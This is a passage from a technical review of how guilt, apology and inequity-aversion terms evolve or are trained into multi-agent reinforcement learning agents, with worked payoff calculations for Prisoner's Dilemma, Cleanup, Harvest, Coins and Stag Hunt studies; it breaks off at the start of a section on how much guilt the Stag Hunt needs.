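Ely and Yilankaya returned to the subject with Eddie Dekel in 2007. In *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, Pardo (2017) summarises their finding that a strict Nash equilibrium (one in which any change of move makes a player worse off) can lose its stability even if agents only very rarely see a signal that fully reveals the other's preferences.

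The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how this can happen. Let each agent recognise its partner's type with probability *p*, independently of the partner. Into a selfish population come a few agents that defect unless they recognise one of their own. Against selfish partners they get 1, exactly as everyone else does. Against each other they get

$$3p^2 + 5p(1-p) + (1-p)^2 = 1 + 3p - p^2,$$

which exceeds 1 for every positive *p*. Even at *p* = 0.01 they have a small advantage and no disadvantage, so they spread.

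A rare but accurate signal can undermine mutual defection, but Pardo then shows that every strict Nash equilibrium remains stable if the signal is almost uninformative, however often it arrives. In the same example, a newcomer that mistakes a selfish partner for one of its own cooperates and gets 0 instead of 1. While newcomers are rare, nearly all their partners are selfish, so they lose more from these mistakes than they gain from occasionally recognizing each other.

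### Guilt after defection

In repeated games, agents can also see what a partner did after defecting. *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2017) used this information in a model of guilt in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

Each agent has a fixed threshold *G* and a guilt level that rises by 1 when it does something it considers wrong. When the level reaches the threshold, the agent can lower it by 1 by apologising or punishing itself. This reduces the agent's own payoff by γ and gives the partner nothing. Others decide whether to copy the agent based on its payoff, so guilt is a material disadvantage, not only a subjective one.

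Most of the analysis compares agents that never feel guilt (*G* infinite) with agents that feel it after a single offence (*G* = 0). There are five strategies. Unemotional cooperators and defectors never change their move. Emotional cooperators never defect, so they never lose γ and behave just like unemotional cooperators. An unrepentant agent defects in every round and loses γ each time. A reforming agent defects once, loses γ, and cooperates from then on.

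A hundred agents play and copy one another. An agent compares its average payoff per round with another's, and the further behind it is, the more likely it is to adopt the other's strategy. An agent that is one point behind has a 73% chance of doing so. Agents also occasionally switch strategy at random.

Pereira and colleagues ran two versions. In the first, an agent feels guilty about its own defections whatever the partner does. In the second, it feels guilty only if the partner cooperated, or defected and showed guilt about it. The table gives total payoffs over ten rounds when cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives its partner 2:

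| Agent, partner | Guilt ignores the partner | Guilt depends on the partner |
|---|---|---|
| reforming, reforming | 9 − γ | 9 − γ |
| reforming, unemotional defector | −9 − γ | 0 |
| unemotional defector, reforming | 18 | 0 |
| unemotional defector, unemotional defector | 0 | 0 |

In the first version, a reforming agent that meets an unemotional defector repents after one round and then cooperates with it nine times. Unemotional defectors took over the population at every guilt cost Pereira and colleagues tried. In the second version, the reforming agent sees no remorse in such a partner, feels none itself and keeps defecting. It therefore loses nothing to defectors, and it still gains from playing with others of its own kind.

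The size of the cost also matters. With *c* for the cost of cooperating, *b* for the benefit to the partner and Ω for the number of rounds, reforming agents have the edge over both kinds of defector in pairwise competition when

$$c < \gamma < (\Omega - 1)(b - c).$$

In the example, γ must lie between 1 and 9. The upper limit arises because a reforming agent paired with another earns 9 − γ, while an unemotional defector paired with another earns nothing. The lower limit arises because an unrepentant agent earns 18 − 10γ from a reforming partner, so when γ is small it can show remorse every round and keep exploiting that partner. Pereira and colleagues compare this to pretending to feel guilty.

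Reforming agents do less well when all five strategies compete than the pairwise condition suggests. When the benefit of cooperation was twice its cost, they were the most common type only for γ between about 1 and 1.5, and at γ = 1.1 the population spent 67% of its time in the reforming state. When the benefit was four times the cost, the range widened to between about 1 and 5.

Raising the guilt threshold *G* above zero narrows the pairwise range by lowering its upper limit to (Ω − *G* − 1)(*b* − *c*), which is 4 in the example if *G* is 5. More tolerant agents also start cooperating later, so the best threshold is the lowest one at which reforming agents are about as common as they can get.

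### Apology and faked guilt

None of these agents ever defects by accident. Accidents are a serious problem for a strategy such as grim trigger, which cooperates until its partner defects, even by accident, and then defects for the rest of the game. The agents in *When It's Good to Feel Bad* (Rosenstock and O'Connor, 2018) make the wrong move 1% of the time and can apologise for it.

Their Prisoner's Dilemma has payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The probability of another round is usually 0.95, for an average of 20 rounds. A guilt-prone agent plays grim trigger, except that it apologises after defecting and forgives a partner that apologises. A faker always defects and always apologises, and its apology convinces the partner with probability *p*. The other agents are unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and plain grim triggers.

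An apology can separate honest agents from fakers even if both give up the same number of points to make it. A guilt-prone agent gives up the points once and gets a long run of cooperation in return, while a faker gets a single round of exploitation and then has to apologize again. If fake apologies always work, the faker earns 3 points per round minus the points given up, and each member of an honest pair earns 2. Leaving accidents aside, an apology must then take away more than 1 point to keep fakers out. If fakes sometimes fail, a smaller loss is enough, because one disbelieved apology ends the exploitation for the rest of the game. Longer games also reduce the loss needed.

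Guilt-proneness is then often an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that a few newcomers with another strategy cannot invade a population that plays it. But unconditional defection is always stable as well, and grim trigger is stable unless apologies are free. Rosenstock and O’Connor therefore also measured how many starting populations end in guilt-proneness and how many in defection, using 10,000 simulations with grim trigger left out:

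| Chance that a fake apology works | Apology cost that most favours guilt-proneness |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.4 |
| 90% | 0.2 |
| lower values tested | as close to zero as possible |

Requiring agents to give up some payoff when they apologise is a second-best remedy. Where agents can recognise fakes reasonably well, this requirement mostly hurts honest agents. Making fakers give up more than honest agents always helped. Adding the grim trigger strategy helped guilt-proneness when the sacrifice was small, because it hurt defectors and fakers most. When the sacrifice was large, grim trigger did so well that it displaced guilt-proneness.

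The guilt-prone strategy combines apologizing with forgiving those who apologize. These habits need not go together, and Rosenstock and O'Connor acknowledge that their model does not explain how the two became linked. They also describe guilt-prone as a pattern of behavior, not as a representation of the emotion. An agent that followed the same rule without any social term in its reward would do equally well.

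### Who meets whom

Cooperative agents with hidden preferences can survive if they meet each other more often than they would by chance. Suppose the payoffs are the earlier 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each agent meets its own kind with probability *r* and a random partner otherwise. A rare unconditional cooperator earns 3*r*, while the defectors around it earn 1, so cooperators can start to spread when *r* is above 1/3. In a population of cooperators, a rare defector earns *r* + 5(1 − *r*) = 5 − 4*r*, which is less than the cooperators' 3 only when *r* is above 1/2. When *r* is between 1/3 and 1/2, the two kinds coexist.

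Networks can produce this sort of matching without agents choosing their partners. *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023) returns to the reforming and unrepentant agents and places them in networks, where they interact with their neighbours. Unlike the 2017 model, its model deducts more payoff from agents whose guilt depends on their partner than from agents whose guilt ignores the partner, because the first group has to observe and interpret the partner.

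One study compared a well-mixed population, where everyone meets everyone, with a lattice and a scale-free network, in which a few agents have very many links. On both networks, guilt-prone strategies dominated over a wider range of costs than in the well-mixed population, and cooperation was much higher. Even guilt that does not depend on the partner could evolve, because guilt-prone agents formed clusters that protected them from exploiters.

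A small calculation shows how a cluster can do this. Suppose cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 4, pairs play ten rounds, and every agent has four partners. A reforming agent whose guilt does not depend on its partner gets 27 − γ with a partner of its own kind. With an unemotional defector, it gets −9 − γ and the defector gets 36.

| Partners | Reforming agent | Unemotional defector |
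|---|---|---|
| two of each kind, as in an even mixture | 36 − 4γ | 72 |
| three of its own kind and one of the other, as at the straight edge of a cluster | 72 − 4γ | 36 |

In the mixture, the defector scores higher at any γ. At the edge of a cluster, the reforming agent scores higher as long as γ is below 9, so neighbours tend to copy it and the cluster grows. When cooperating gives the partner only 2, the edge totals become 18 − 4γ for the reforming agent and 18 for the defector, so the defector scores higher there too. How much clustering helps therefore depends on the game.

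### Evolving the reward function itself

In all these models the researchers write the strategies by hand. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) instead used evolution to find the social term for agents that learn to play Cleanup and Harvest. A neural network with two hidden units, called the reward network, computes this term from the reward traces of all five players.

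Within its lifetime, an agent learns a policy that maximises its subjective reward. On a slower timescale, evolution copies the more successful members of a population of 50 and makes small random changes to their reward networks. Success is measured by game reward, including losses from fines.

The experiments varied who owned a reward network and who played with whom. Random matching draws five players from the population. Assortative matching ranks agents by recent cooperativeness and groups those of similar rank. In Cleanup, an agent ranks higher the more steps it spent cleaning in its last episode. In Harvest, an agent ranks higher the further its return falls below the group's average. This measure is crude because a clumsy or unlucky agent ranks as high as a considerate one.

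| Reward network | Matching | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none | random | collective return near 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
| none | assortative | no better |
| one for each agent | random | no better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| one for each agent | assortative | very high in both games |
| one shared by all five players | random | as high as with assortative matching |

(The 400 in Harvest is what agents get if they all collect apples as fast as they can.)

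With random matching, individual reward networks tended to become selfish, as the simple calculation for hidden preferences predicts. Assortative matching without the social term had no effect, so both were necessary.

Shared reward networks form a population separate from the policies. In each episode, all five players use the same reward network but keep their own policies. A policy's success depends on its own agent's return, and a reward network's on the collective return. The results matched those of the hand-built inequity aversion of Hughes and colleagues, and no agent needed information about how cooperative the others were.

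Wang and colleagues showed that selection on collective return can produce a useful social term in the reward. They did not test whether that term would last among selfish neighbours, because everyone in an episode has the same reward network and so no group mixes social and selfish ones.

The evolved networks also differed between games. In Cleanup, one of the two output weights shrank to nearly zero, and Wang and colleagues conclude that agents only needed to find other agents' rewards rewarding, which resembles empathic weighting. In Harvest, the two weights were large and had opposite signs, and Wang and colleagues suggest that agents there also needed some way to keep others from taking too many apples. A variant that used each agent's expected rewards instead of its recent ones did worse and was less stable, probably because agents first had to learn to predict their rewards.

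### Where designed agents differ

Engineered agents do not have to reproduce, so an operator that runs all the agents in a system can give them the same social term and keep it, even if selfish agents would earn more. Selection resumes when many operators each choose their own agents and replace the ones that earn less. The calculations for hidden preferences then apply to the operators' choices.

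Another difference is that Pereira and colleagues subtract the guilt penalty γ from the payoff that others imitate, whereas a guilt term lowers a learner's subjective reward but not its game reward. For selection, such guilt has γ = 0, which violates the lower limit in their condition. A partner could display guilt without losing game reward, keep defecting and collect 18 from a reforming agent. Displays of guilt between artificial agents would therefore have to reduce the displaying agent's game reward, or the agents would need better evidence of each other's intentions.

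The unrepentant agent incurs a guilt penalty in all ten rounds because its behavior is fixed, whereas a learner would adjust. A large enough subjective penalty on every defection would make cooperation dominant for the learner, as in the one-shot game. If the penalty applies only to defecting on a cooperator, the game becomes a Stag Hunt, as with inequity aversion, and learners may still settle on mutual defection.

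Finally, these agents recognise defection without error, and most of them have some reliable sign of what their partner is like. In principle, software could signal its character more reliably than a human face does, since an operator can publish an agent's reward function. But the reward function does not determine what the agent learned, and an operator might publish one function and train on another. Wang and colleagues gave their agents perfect knowledge of one another's rewards, and they list noisy signals and deception among the natural extensions.

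## Training experiments with inequity aversion

In a training experiment, a designer rather than evolutionary selection determines which social term the agents have. The designer gives the term to agents that start from random behavior and observes what they learn. *Inequity aversion resolves intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), an early version of their paper on Cleanup and Harvest, did this with the Fehr–Schmidt formula. Later papers on social reward terms often extend this paper's agent or use that agent as a baseline.

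### From payoffs to reward traces

The one-shot formula compares final payoffs. For games of many steps, Hughes and colleagues compare reward traces instead. The trace of player $j$ changes at each step by the rule

$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t,$$

where γ is the discount factor and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old rewards fade. The subjective reward is then

$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \alpha B_i^t - \beta A_i^t.$$

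Here $B_i^t$ is the average amount by which the other players' traces exceed the agent's, counting players who are not ahead of it as zero. Similarly, $A_i^t$ is the average amount by which the agent's trace exceeds theirs, counting players who are not behind it as zero. This is the one-shot formula with traces in place of payoffs, except that the first term is the reward from the current step alone. Each agent can see every player's trace.

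After trying a range of weights, Hughes and colleagues got their best results with alpha at 5 and beta at 0.05. That beta looks negligible, given that the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma required more than 0.4. But an apple remains in the trace after the agent has eaten it, and the agent pays for its lead again at every step. Suppose an agent that is level with the others eats one apple and nobody else eats for a while. Its lead is 1, then γλ, then (γλ)², and so on, so the total penalty is

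$$\beta\left(1 + \gamma\lambda + (\gamma\lambda)^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{\beta}{1-\gamma\lambda}.$$

Demir and colleagues, who use the same formula, set γ to 0.99 and λ to 0.9. The sum is then about 9.2, and a beta of 0.05 takes away 0.46 of the apple's value, not 0.05. (Discounting the later penalties brings this down to 0.42.) The table shows how strongly the result depends on the decay of the trace, for a group of five with alpha at 5 and beta at 0.05:

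| γλ | Total penalty for eating one apple while ahead of everyone | Total penalty when one other agent, already ahead, eats one apple |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no memory) | 0.05 | 1.25 |
| 0.891 | 0.46 | 11.5 |
| 0.95 | 1.0 | 25 |
| 0.97 | 1.7 | 42 |

Once beta exceeds 1 − γλ, an agent that is ahead loses more than it gains by eating an apple. With Demir and colleagues' decay rate, this threshold is only 0.11. When Mohamed and colleagues gave agents a strong aversion to being ahead in Cleanup, the agents stopped eating. Beta values from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the traces decay at the same rate.

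### Five learners in two games

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), a deep reinforcement learning algorithm. Each agent has an actor, which is its policy, and a critic, which estimates the subjective reward still to come from the current state, $V(s)$. After $k$ steps the algorithm computes the advantage

$$A_t = \sum_{m=0}^{k-1}\gamma^m u_{t+m} + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t),$$

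which is how much better things went than the critic expected. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. For each agent, 24 workers play separate copies of the game at the same time and contribute updates. The social term enters through $u$, so the critic learns to predict the penalties along with the apples.

The two aversions had almost opposite effects in the two games:

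| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| No social term | little cooperation | little cooperation |
| Aversion to being ahead | large improvement, if a large proportion of the group has it | small improvement, even when all five agents have it |
| Aversion to being behind | no improvement | large improvement, even when only one agent in five has it |

In Cleanup, groups of five agents averse to being ahead settled into a pattern in which two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to a clear learning signal. An agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by cleaning, because cleaning makes apples grow for the others, and it soon learns this by trial and error.

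Aversion to being behind gives agents no incentive to clean the river. An agent that leaves the apples to clean falls behind those that stay, so this reward term penalises it for cleaning. The agent can fine free riders, but a fine doesn't make cleaning more attractive to anybody.

In Harvest, an agent's lead over the group has little to do with how many apples grow around the one it is about to eat, so aversion to being ahead is a noisy signal of when to leave an apple uneaten.

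Aversion to being behind works in Harvest through the fining beam. Suppose an agent's trace is 3 below that of one over-harvester. With alpha at 5 and four other players, this gap subtracts 5/4 × 3 = 3.75 from the agent's reward at every step. A successful fine takes 1 from the agent's trace and 50 from the target's, which more than closes the gap but puts the agent slightly further behind everybody else. With a γλ of 0.891, about 5 of those 50 points remain after 20 steps, so the effect lasts. The agent benefits from the fine, but the group loses 51 points of game reward.

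One such agent is enough because it can fine all the others, and it does so just as they over-harvest. But Hughes and colleagues call this route to cooperation grossly inefficient. A group that eats 1,000 apples and issues ten successful fines has a collective return of 490, about half of what the apple count alone would suggest.

In Fehr and Schmidt's analysis, the threat of punishment could deter offences without being carried out, because players foresee it. A3C agents learn about fines by receiving them, and exploration keeps producing new offences, so a group of learning agents can be expected to lose reward by carrying out at least some punishments.

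### How the terms move the payoff lines

A Schelling diagram makes it easier to see why aversion to being ahead needs many averse agents to work, while aversion to being behind needs only one. Hughes and colleagues find equilibria by comparing the payoff lines for cooperators and defectors. The number of cooperators tends to rise where the cooperators' line is higher and fall where the defectors' line is higher. In their account, aversion to being ahead directly reduces what a defector gains over a cooperator, while aversion to being behind reduces it indirectly, through fines.

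An invented five-player game shows both. Cooperating costs a player 2 and gives every player 1, including the cooperator. A player whose group contains ℓ *other* cooperators gets ℓ − 1 by cooperating and ℓ by defecting. A defector is 2 ahead of each cooperator and level with the other defectors, so aversion to being ahead reduces its subjective payoff by beta × ℓ/2. The table uses a beta of 0.8 with the one-shot formula, and alternatively an enforcer whose fines cost each defector 1.5:

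| Other cooperators (ℓ) | Cooperate | Defect, no social term | Defect, beta of 0.8 | Defect, with fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

With a beta of 0.8, cooperating becomes the better choice only when at least three others cooperate, because a defector among defectors isn't ahead of anyone and so feels no guilt. Cooperation in a group of five can therefore survive one selfish player who always defects, but not two, since each of the remaining three would then see at most two other cooperators. Fines lower the defectors' payoff line by the same amount at every ℓ, which makes cooperating the better choice throughout, however many players share the enforcer's aversion.

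Hughes and colleagues add that defecting in a complicated game is a skill that takes practice. An agent that already cooperates will defect clumsily at first, and if the extra payoff doesn't make up for the clumsiness, it goes back to cooperating. A social term may therefore work even when it leaves the defectors' line slightly above the cooperators'. In the invented game, if a beginner loses 0.5 through clumsiness, a beta above 0.25 protects full cooperation from beginners, while protecting it from skilled defectors takes a beta above 0.5. The lower threshold is enough only if the agents started out cooperative, and it would stop being enough if an agent got enough practice at defecting.

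### The delay experiment

Inequity aversion changes the payoffs, and it may also help agents with temporal credit assignment, the problem of learning which actions led to which later outcomes. An agent that stays in the apple field while the river fills with waste gets apples now but will have none later. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away for less than 1%. Even without discounting, the agent has to separate the effect of one decision from everything else that happened in between.

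According to Hughes and colleagues, the social term acts as an early warning. Defecting brings quick gains, so an agent averse to being ahead is soon penalized for it. An agent averse to being behind is penalized as soon as another agent over-harvests, and by fining the over-harvester, it gives that agent quick feedback too.

To test this, they kept the social term but delayed it. They delayed the penalty for being ahead in Cleanup, where they measured the collective return, and the penalty for being behind in Harvest, where they measured how many apples the group ate. The delay removed the benefit in both games.

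An agent that could trace every penalty back to its cause would lose little from a delay, because it would still face nearly the same penalties for the same behavior. The result is therefore good evidence that timing matters to these learners, but weaker evidence for the early-warning account, because a late penalty falls on whatever the agent is doing when it arrives and so may mislead the agent as well as fail to inform it.

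The undelayed term also changes both which policies earn the most reward and how early the agent gets feedback. The experiment shows that the changed incentives are not enough when feedback comes late, but it doesn't test whether early feedback would be enough with the original incentives. A potential-based bonus for a clean river would help separate the two effects, since it gives early feedback without changing the equilibria.

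### Buttons in place of a dictator game

In the dictator game, a laboratory experiment, one subject decides how much of a sum of money to give to an anonymous recipient. Selfish subjects would give nothing, but most subjects give between 10% and 50%. Hughes and colleagues built three gridworld versions of the game to test whether their agents are also less than fully selfish. Two agents are in separate rooms and can affect each other only through a button.

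- In *Dictate apples*, all the apples start in the left room. The left agent can send every apple it has not yet eaten to the right room.
- In *Give apples*, the left room starts with twice as many apples as the right. The left agent can add apples to the right room without losing any of its own.
- In *Take apples*, the left room again starts with twice as many. The right agent can remove the uneaten apples from the left room, but doesn't get them.

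The agents without a social term did not learn to press the button in any version. Agents averse to being ahead pressed it significantly more often in *Dictate apples* and *Give apples*, and agents averse to being behind pressed it in *Take apples*.

The formula predicts this pattern, but the three games don't require equally strong inequity aversion. In *Give apples*, any positive beta gives the agent a reason to press, because giving doesn't reduce its own total. In *Dictate apples*, each apple given lowers the agent's own total by 1 and its lead by 2, so giving is worthwhile only if a one-apple lead brings more than half an apple in penalties. With a beta of 0.05, that requires a γλ above roughly 0.9. Inequity aversion is less attractive in *Take apples*, where the agent destroys someone else's apples and gains only a smaller gap.

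These results confirm that the trace version of the formula behaves like the original. They add little evidence that people are inequity-averse, because Fehr and Schmidt designed the formula to fit experiments of this kind.

### Later tests of the same term

Later experiments with equal agents give mixed results. In a ten-agent Harvest game, Demir and colleagues found that inequity-averse agents, with alpha at 3 and beta at 0.05, did better than selfish ones. Both were trained with independent Q-learning, in which each agent learns the value of each action, so the benefit does not depend on A3C.

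*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* uses inequity aversion as a baseline in two-agent versions of both games. The Cleanup version is harder than usual because the cleaning beam fails half the time. The table compares inequity-averse pairs with selfish pairs and with pairs whose members each receive the group's average reward:

| Game and reward | Collective reward per step | Equality | Cleaning actions per step |
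|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup, selfish | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Cleanup, group average | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Cleanup, inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Harvest, selfish | 0.49 | 0.99 | – |
| Harvest, group average | 0.58 | 0.88 | – |
| Harvest, inequity aversion | 0.43 | 0.93 | – |

(The equality index here runs from 0, when one agent takes everything, to 1.)

Inequity aversion made the Cleanup pairs much more equal but didn't make them clean more. Both agents cleaned regularly in 2 of 10 runs, only one did in 7, and neither did in 1. The pairs became more equal mainly because the free rider learned to leave some apples for the cleaner. This reduces the free rider's lead, so an agent that is ahead doesn't always learn through trial and error to clean the river.

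In Harvest, the inequity-averse pair did slightly worse than the selfish pair, and hardly any apples were left at the end of an episode. The difference of 0.06 doesn't mean much because the comparison used a single random seed. But the selfish pair already had an equality of 0.99, so there was almost no inequality to penalise, and the penalty doesn't stop two agents from depleting the apples at the same rate.

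Mohamed and colleagues reported the worst result for the inequity-aversion term. In a rerun with seven agents and the original fines, they gave inequity-averse agents the others' true rewards and got a mean collective return of −1,935 in Harvest. Demir and colleagues' beam removes its target for 25 steps but deducts no reward, so aversion to being behind cannot lower the group's return through fines. The fines may explain part of the disagreement, although the studies also differ in their algorithms, maps and weights.

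### Unequal agents

The agents in all of these groups have the same abilities and earn the same reward for an apple, so a gap in rewards is at least weak evidence that someone has free-ridden. When agents differ, a gap may show only that one of them was better off to begin with. Demir and colleagues argue that comparing raw rewards in such groups can make a worse-off agent defect.

Their Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, in which a repeat offender serves five years more than a first-time offender would, shows how. To normalise the payoffs, Demir and colleagues place each prisoner's result on a scale from that prisoner's worst outcome (0) to its best (1):

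| Who defects | Payoffs (first-time, repeat) | Raw gap | Normalised payoffs | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | −1, −6 | 5 | 0.67, 0.67 | 0 |
| only the repeat offender | −3, −5 | 2 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| only the first-time offender | 0, −8 | 8 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| both | −2, −7 | 5 | 0.33, 0.33 | 0 |

If inequity is measured by the raw gap between sentences, the repeat offender is behind in every outcome. Whatever the other prisoner does, defecting shortens the repeat offender's sentence by one year and narrows the gap by three, so its advantage from defecting grows from 1 to 1 + 3 × alpha. The first-time offender is always ahead, and cooperating narrows its lead by three years. Once its beta exceeds 1/3, it cooperates whatever the other does. In the only equilibrium, the first-time offender cooperates and serves three years, while the repeat offender defects and serves five. Without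 the inequity-aversion term, both would defect; with it, the repeat offender exploits the first-time offender.

With normalised gaps, defecting on a cooperator creates a gap that mutual cooperation doesn't have. Each prisoner then prefers to cooperate with a cooperator when beta is above 1, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium again, while mutual defection remains one. Fehr and Schmidt's limit of 1 on beta doesn't apply here because the payoffs are in years and the gap is on a scale from 0 to 1.

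In multi-step games, Demir and colleagues apply the same idea to reward traces:

$$\text{normalised trace} = \frac{\text{current trace} - \text{lowest trace}}{\text{highest trace} - \text{lowest trace}},$$

where the lowest and highest values are those that the agent's own trace has reached so far. Only the social term uses the normalised trace, and the game rewards stay as they are.

Their second change multiplies both alpha and beta by a number specific to each type of agent, so that agents with more influence on the game have a stronger social term. Multiplying out Demir and colleagues' settings gives these weights:

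| Game variant | Agent | Multiplier | Alpha | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, unequal rewards | low-reward | 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Coins, unequal rewards | high-reward | 12 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Coins, unequal coin supply | supply-shifting | 8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Coins, unequal coin supply | standard | 13.5 | 0.675 | 1.35 |
| Harvest, unequal rewards | low-reward | 4 | 12 | 0.2 |
| Harvest, unequal rewards | high-reward | 6 | 18 | 0.3 |
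| Harvest, unequal beams | standard | 4 | 12 | 0.2 |
| Harvest, unequal beams | wide-beam | 6 | 18 | 0.3 |

The third change removes the need for agents to see everyone's rewards. Each agent keeps an estimate of every other agent's normalised trace and the time it was last updated. When another agent is in view (within an 11-by-11 window in Harvest), the observing agent updates its estimate to that agent's current value. When the other agent is out of view, the observing agent copies the most recent estimate held by any agent it can see. Information thus passes from agent to agent, which works only if they report truthfully.

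Coins is a game for a red and a blue agent. Picking up any coin earns 1, but picking up a coin of the other agent's colour also makes the other agent lose 2. Selfish learners take every coin they can. Half of these coins are the other agent's colour, so each pickup adds 1 to the total and removes 1 on average, and returns end up near zero. In the variant with unequal rewards, one agent earns 0.5 per coin and the other 1.5, and the losses scale in the same way. Plain inequity aversion produced some cooperation in this variant, but the high-reward agent in particular had trouble learning to cooperate. With all three changes, both agents learned to take only coins of their own colour, and they learned this faster.

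In the other Coins variant, when the supply-shifting agent takes the other agent's coin, only coins of the supply-shifting agent's colour appear for the next 25 steps. This hurts the supply-shifting agent when both agents are selfish, because the standard agent takes most of those coins. The modified term again led to full cooperation much sooner than plain inequity aversion.

The clearest failure of raw comparison came in Harvest, where five agents received 0.5 per apple and five received 1.5. If every agent eats one apple every ten steps, the average traces are about 0.46 and 1.38. With alpha at 3, a low-reward agent's penalty for being behind is 3/9 × 5 × 0.92, or about 1.5 per step. This is thirty times the 0.05 per step it gets from apples, even though all the agents behave identically. Demir and colleagues report that low-reward agents trained with the plain term stopped moving, and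 the high-reward agents took the remaining apples. Because fewer agents were harvesting, the high-reward agents also scored well on sustainability.

Demir and colleagues found a different failure with social value orientation. Their version of this term penalises an agent when the ratio between the others' average trace and its own differs from a target, in this case equality. Low-reward and high-reward agents hit others with the beam equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of play. They conclude that the low-reward agents were aiming at the high-reward agents to narrow the gap. With the three changes, this difference disappeared.

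In the Harvest variant with unequal beams, plain inequity aversion improved on selfish learning but widened the gap between the two types of agent. The modified version closed this gap.

These comparisons cover ten runs each, but they compare the original terms only with versions that have all three changes, so they don't show how much each change contributes. In Coins, each agent sees the whole grid, so local feedback cannot explain the improvement. The multipliers are harder to judge because the designer chose them separately for each game and type of agent.

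Normalising can also hide unfair treatment that a fairness term might be meant to detect. An agent's scale runs from the worst to the best result it has had. If others exploit it from the start, its best result is low, and it can be near the top of its scale while getting very little. Raw comparison has the opposite problem, because it treats a natural disadvantage as unfair treatment.

### Groups that learned together

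Training a group together is a sound way to show that a social reward term can lead the group out of a dilemma. The weights in Hughes and colleagues' results call for some caution, because they searched for good values in the same games on which they report. Mohamed and colleagues chose weights using three random seeds and then trained afresh on eight others. This guards against a lucky seed, but it doesn't test the weights in other games or with other kinds of partner.

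Hughes and colleagues' experiments with mixed groups in Harvest come closest to testing how selfish agents respond. Four selfish agents learned restraint alongside one agent that fined them, so a single enforcer can change the behavior of agents whose reward has no social term. This result doesn't show that the selfish agents would hold back if the enforcer left. Continued training without it would probably undo what they learned, since they have no other reason for restraint.

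An agent averse only to being ahead has the opposite weakness, in that it may let others exploit it. With alpha at zero, a free rider that pulls ahead adds no penalty to the cleaner's reward, so the cleaner has no motive to retaliate. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, such an agent would still defect against a known defector. But in Cleanup, agents can't eat unless someone cleans, so an agent may do better by cleaning even when its partner doesn't. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, even pairs of selfish agents ended up with one cleaner and one free rider in all ten runs.

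Joint training can hide this weakness if no agent has learned to exploit it. To measure exploitation, a researcher could stop training the guilty agents, train a selfish newcomer against them, and compare what the newcomer earns by free-riding with what it would earn by doing its share of the cleaning.

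## Training experiments with guilt

Expectation-based guilt depends on what another player expected to earn, which learners can't observe directly in any environment. Nguyen and colleagues therefore gave each learner a simple theory of mind (a model of what another agent thinks) to estimate this expectation. They tested the agent in versions of the Stag Hunt.

### From beliefs to a penalty

In the main matrix game, each player gets 40 if both hunt stag and 20 if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that player gets 0 and the other gets 30.

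The agent keeps two probabilities. The first, *p*, is its belief that the partner hunts stag. The second, *q*, is how likely it thinks the partner considers it to hunt stag. It also keeps a confidence *c*, between 0 and 1, in its own predictions of the partner. After each round both players learn what the other did, and the agent goes through six steps:

1. It predicts the partner's choice by treating the partner as a selfish player who believes *q*. Stag would earn such a partner 40*q* and hare 20 + 10*q*, so the agent predicts stag only if *q* is above 2/3.
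2. It multiplies its confidence by 1 − λ, where λ is a learning rate, and adds λ if the prediction was right.
3. It moves *p* towards its prediction. The new *p* is (1 − *c*)*p*, plus *c* if it predicted stag.
4. It moves *q* towards its own actual choice. The new *q* is (1 − *c*)*q*, plus *c* if it hunted stag.
5. It works out the payoff it credits the partner with expecting, φ = 40*pq* + 30(1 − *p*)*q* + 20(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).
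6. It subtracts theta × max(0, φ − the partner's actual payoff) from its own game reward, and learns from the result.

Two details of this procedure are a little odd. In step 3 the agent moves *p* towards its prediction whatever the partner did, so the partner's choice affects *p* only through the confidence. The agent also updates its beliefs before it computes the penalty, so hunting hare lowers the expectation it then has to meet. In Battigalli and Dufwenberg's formula, the expectation dates from before play.

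The order can matter a lot. Suppose *p*, *q* and *c* all start at 0.5 and λ is 0.2 (invented values). The agent then estimates that the partner expects 22.5 before the round, and predicts hare.

| Agent, partner | New *c* | New *p* | New *q* | New φ | Partner gets | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hare, hare | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 19.2 | 20 | 0 |
| hare, stag | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 19.7 | 0 | 19.7 |
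| stag, hare | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 28.8 | 30 | 0 |
| stag, stag | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 27.3 | 40 | 0 |

Two hare hunters would each have let the other down by 2.5 relative to the earlier expectation, but neither incurs any guilt after the update. When confidence is low, beliefs barely change, so an expectation the agent built up by hunting stag can persist after one defection.

### How much guilt the Stag Hunt needs

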